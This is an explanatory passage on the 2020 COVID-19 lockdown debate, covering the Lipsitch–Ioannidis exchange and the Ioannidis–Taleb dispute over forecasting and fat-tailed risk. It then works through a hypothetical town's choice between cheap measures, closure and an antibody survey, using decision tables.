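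Lipsitch made a strong case for acting immediately but said little about how long restrictions should last. He admitted that months or years of intense distancing were hard to imagine, and hoped that the time gained would produce treatments, vaccines or other measures. Ioannidis accepted that short lockdowns might be bearable. The two men spoke by phone before Lipsitch wrote his reply, and Lipsitch found they had more in common than he had thought.

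In June 2020, Ioannidis and two co-authors denied that his essay had told governments to wait, writing that a fair reader would see it "says exactly the opposite". He never told governments to wait in the essay, but he did not clearly urge them to act either. He ended it by comparing lockdown to jumping off a cliff and asking for data to justify the jump, so readers had good reason to think he wanted the data first.

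The same co-authors defended the 10,000 figure as one end of a range that also included 50 million deaths. But the 10,000 was for the United States, while the high figure was for the world. The assumptions behind the 10,000 would give about 225,000 deaths worldwide. In the essay, Ioannidis had put the high figure at more than 40 million and said he did "not espouse" it.

### Ioannidis and Taleb on forecasts and extreme risks

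In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters invited Ioannidis and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on extreme risks, to debate whether COVID-19 forecasting had failed. According to the institute's *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), both thought it had, for different reasons. Ioannidis thought decision-makers needed forecasts but considered the existing ones unreliable and too pessimistic. Taleb thought no single-number forecast could be a sound basis for pandemic decisions.

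*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) lists many inaccurate forecasts. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of reopening, but 896 people died. New York's governor warned that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. Some of that gap may be due to the lockdown rather than forecasting error. In the later version of 25 June, Ioannidis and colleagues wrote that modellers had forecast a need for 140,000 *intensive-care* beds, although their earlier table gave that number for all hospital beds and up to 40,000 for intensive care.

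Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argued in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that pandemic deaths have a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which a few enormous events account for most of the total. They relied on *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), in which Cirillo and Taleb analysed epidemics from the past 2,500 years. In such a distribution, the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α) when x is large. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that α is below 1. If α were 0.5, epidemics ten times as deadly would be only about three times as rare. The average of past epidemics would then be a poor guide to the next one.

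Taleb and colleagues also argued that uncertainty about an epidemic's growth makes the expected harm larger. Suppose infections will multiply by either 1.5 or 2.5 each week, with equal probability. After ten weeks they will have grown 58-fold or about 9,500-fold, an average of about 4,800. If they doubled each week, which is the average of the two rates, they would grow 1,024-fold. A government that does not know the growth rate should therefore be more worried than one that knows infections will double each week. Taleb and colleagues also rejected Ioannidis's comparison of COVID-19 with the risk of driving, because car accidents are not contagious.

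Ioannidis and colleagues objected that Cirillo and Taleb had studied only the 72 most noticed epidemics, and that thousands of forgotten outbreaks might each have killed more than 1,000 people. Taleb and colleagues replied that they had deliberately studied large epidemics, and that random subsets of 30 gave similar results. Random subsets of a biased list are also biased, so that check does not fully answer the objection. But leaving out small epidemics need not change the pattern among the largest ones. It mainly affects the estimated chance that a new outbreak will become one of the largest, and by March 2020 COVID-19 was already much more serious than a typical new outbreak.

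Taleb and colleagues compared early action to buying fire insurance before there is a fire. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that insurance makes sense only at a reasonable price, and that a long, strict lockdown might be like a policy that costs more than the house. They also asked how unlikely a disaster has to be before a government can ignore it, and Taleb and colleagues did not give a number. Ioannidis and colleagues argued that governments that consider the worst case for the virus should also consider the worst case for the measures against it. They cited an estimate that prolonged lockdowns could cause 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis by 2025.

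This is a strong objection to using extreme risks alone to justify any measure for any length of time, which Taleb and colleagues did not do. They preferred quarantines for travellers, limits on superspreading events and cheap measures such as masks. They described lockdowns as a consequence of failing to do these things early, and useful only temporarily. They also pointed out that people avoid restaurants and travel during a pandemic even without an order, so lockdowns do not cause all the economic damage. Ioannidis and colleagues called immediate "better-safe-than-sorry" responses legitimate until better data arrived. Both sides therefore accepted early precautions, and disagreed mainly about how much later evidence should change them.

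### Choosing when the range is wide

Suppose half of the invented town's 100,000 residents will catch a new virus, and the IFR is somewhere between 0.1% and 1%. If the town does nothing, between 50 and 500 people will die. Mild measures, such as masks and a ban on large gatherings, would prevent 20% of the deaths. A long closure of schools and businesses would prevent 60%. The council counts the harm from the mild measures as equal to 5 deaths and the harm from the closure as equal to 100. The table shows the remaining deaths plus this harm.

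| Choice | Total harm if the IFR is 0.1% | Total harm if the IFR is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 500 |
| Cheap measures | 45 | 405 |
| Long closure | 120 | 300 |

The range allows for a tenfold difference in deaths, but the cheap measures are better than doing nothing at either end, so the council can adopt them without knowing the IFR.

Whether to close schools and businesses depends on where the IFR falls in the range and how much harm closing would do. A closure is worse than the cheap measures if the IFR is 0.1%, better if it is 1%, and equal to them at about 0.48%. Closing would be the better choice across the whole range if it did less harm than 25 deaths, and the worse choice if it did more harm than 205. The council needs a better estimate of the IFR only if the harm is between those values.

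The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Relying on lighter measures when the IFR is 1% adds 105 to the total harm, while closing when it is 0.1% adds 75. Manski's minimax regret rule would therefore favour closing. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, likewise described the risks as "far from symmetric" and underestimating the spread as the more serious error. In the town, which mistake is worse depends on the figures the council chose. If the closure did as much harm as 150 deaths, closing unnecessarily would be the worse mistake.

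#### When to pay for better data

Suppose the council considers IFRs of 0.1% and 1% equally likely, and a random antibody survey would show in two weeks which is correct. If the council waits for the result before closing, the closure will prevent only 30% of deaths instead of 60%. At an IFR of 1%, the total harm with a late closure would be equivalent to 450 deaths, so the council would do better to keep the less disruptive measures. The council could instead close at once and reopen after two weeks if the IFR turned out to be low. Those two weeks of closure would do as much harm as 10 deaths.

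| Plan | IFR 0.1% | IFR 1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap measures only | 45 | 405 | 225 |
| Long closure, no survey | 120 | 300 | 210 |
| Survey first, then decide | 45 | 405 | 225 |
| Close at once, survey, reopen if the IFR is low | 55 | 300 | 177.5 |

If the council waits, the survey is worthless because the result comes too late to change what the council does. If the council closes first, the survey lowers the average harm from 210 to 177.5, so it is worth paying for if it costs less than the equivalent of 32.5 deaths. Closing first and then surveying combines Lipsitch's call to act immediately with Ioannidis's call for random testing, but it works only if the council reopens when the IFR turns out to be low.

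Real surveys give ranges instead of exact answers, but a range can be enough to make a decision. If the survey put the IFR between 0.5% and 1%, every value would be above the 0.48% at which closing becomes the better choice. The council could keep the town closed without paying for another survey, even though the number of deaths would still be uncertain by a factor of two.
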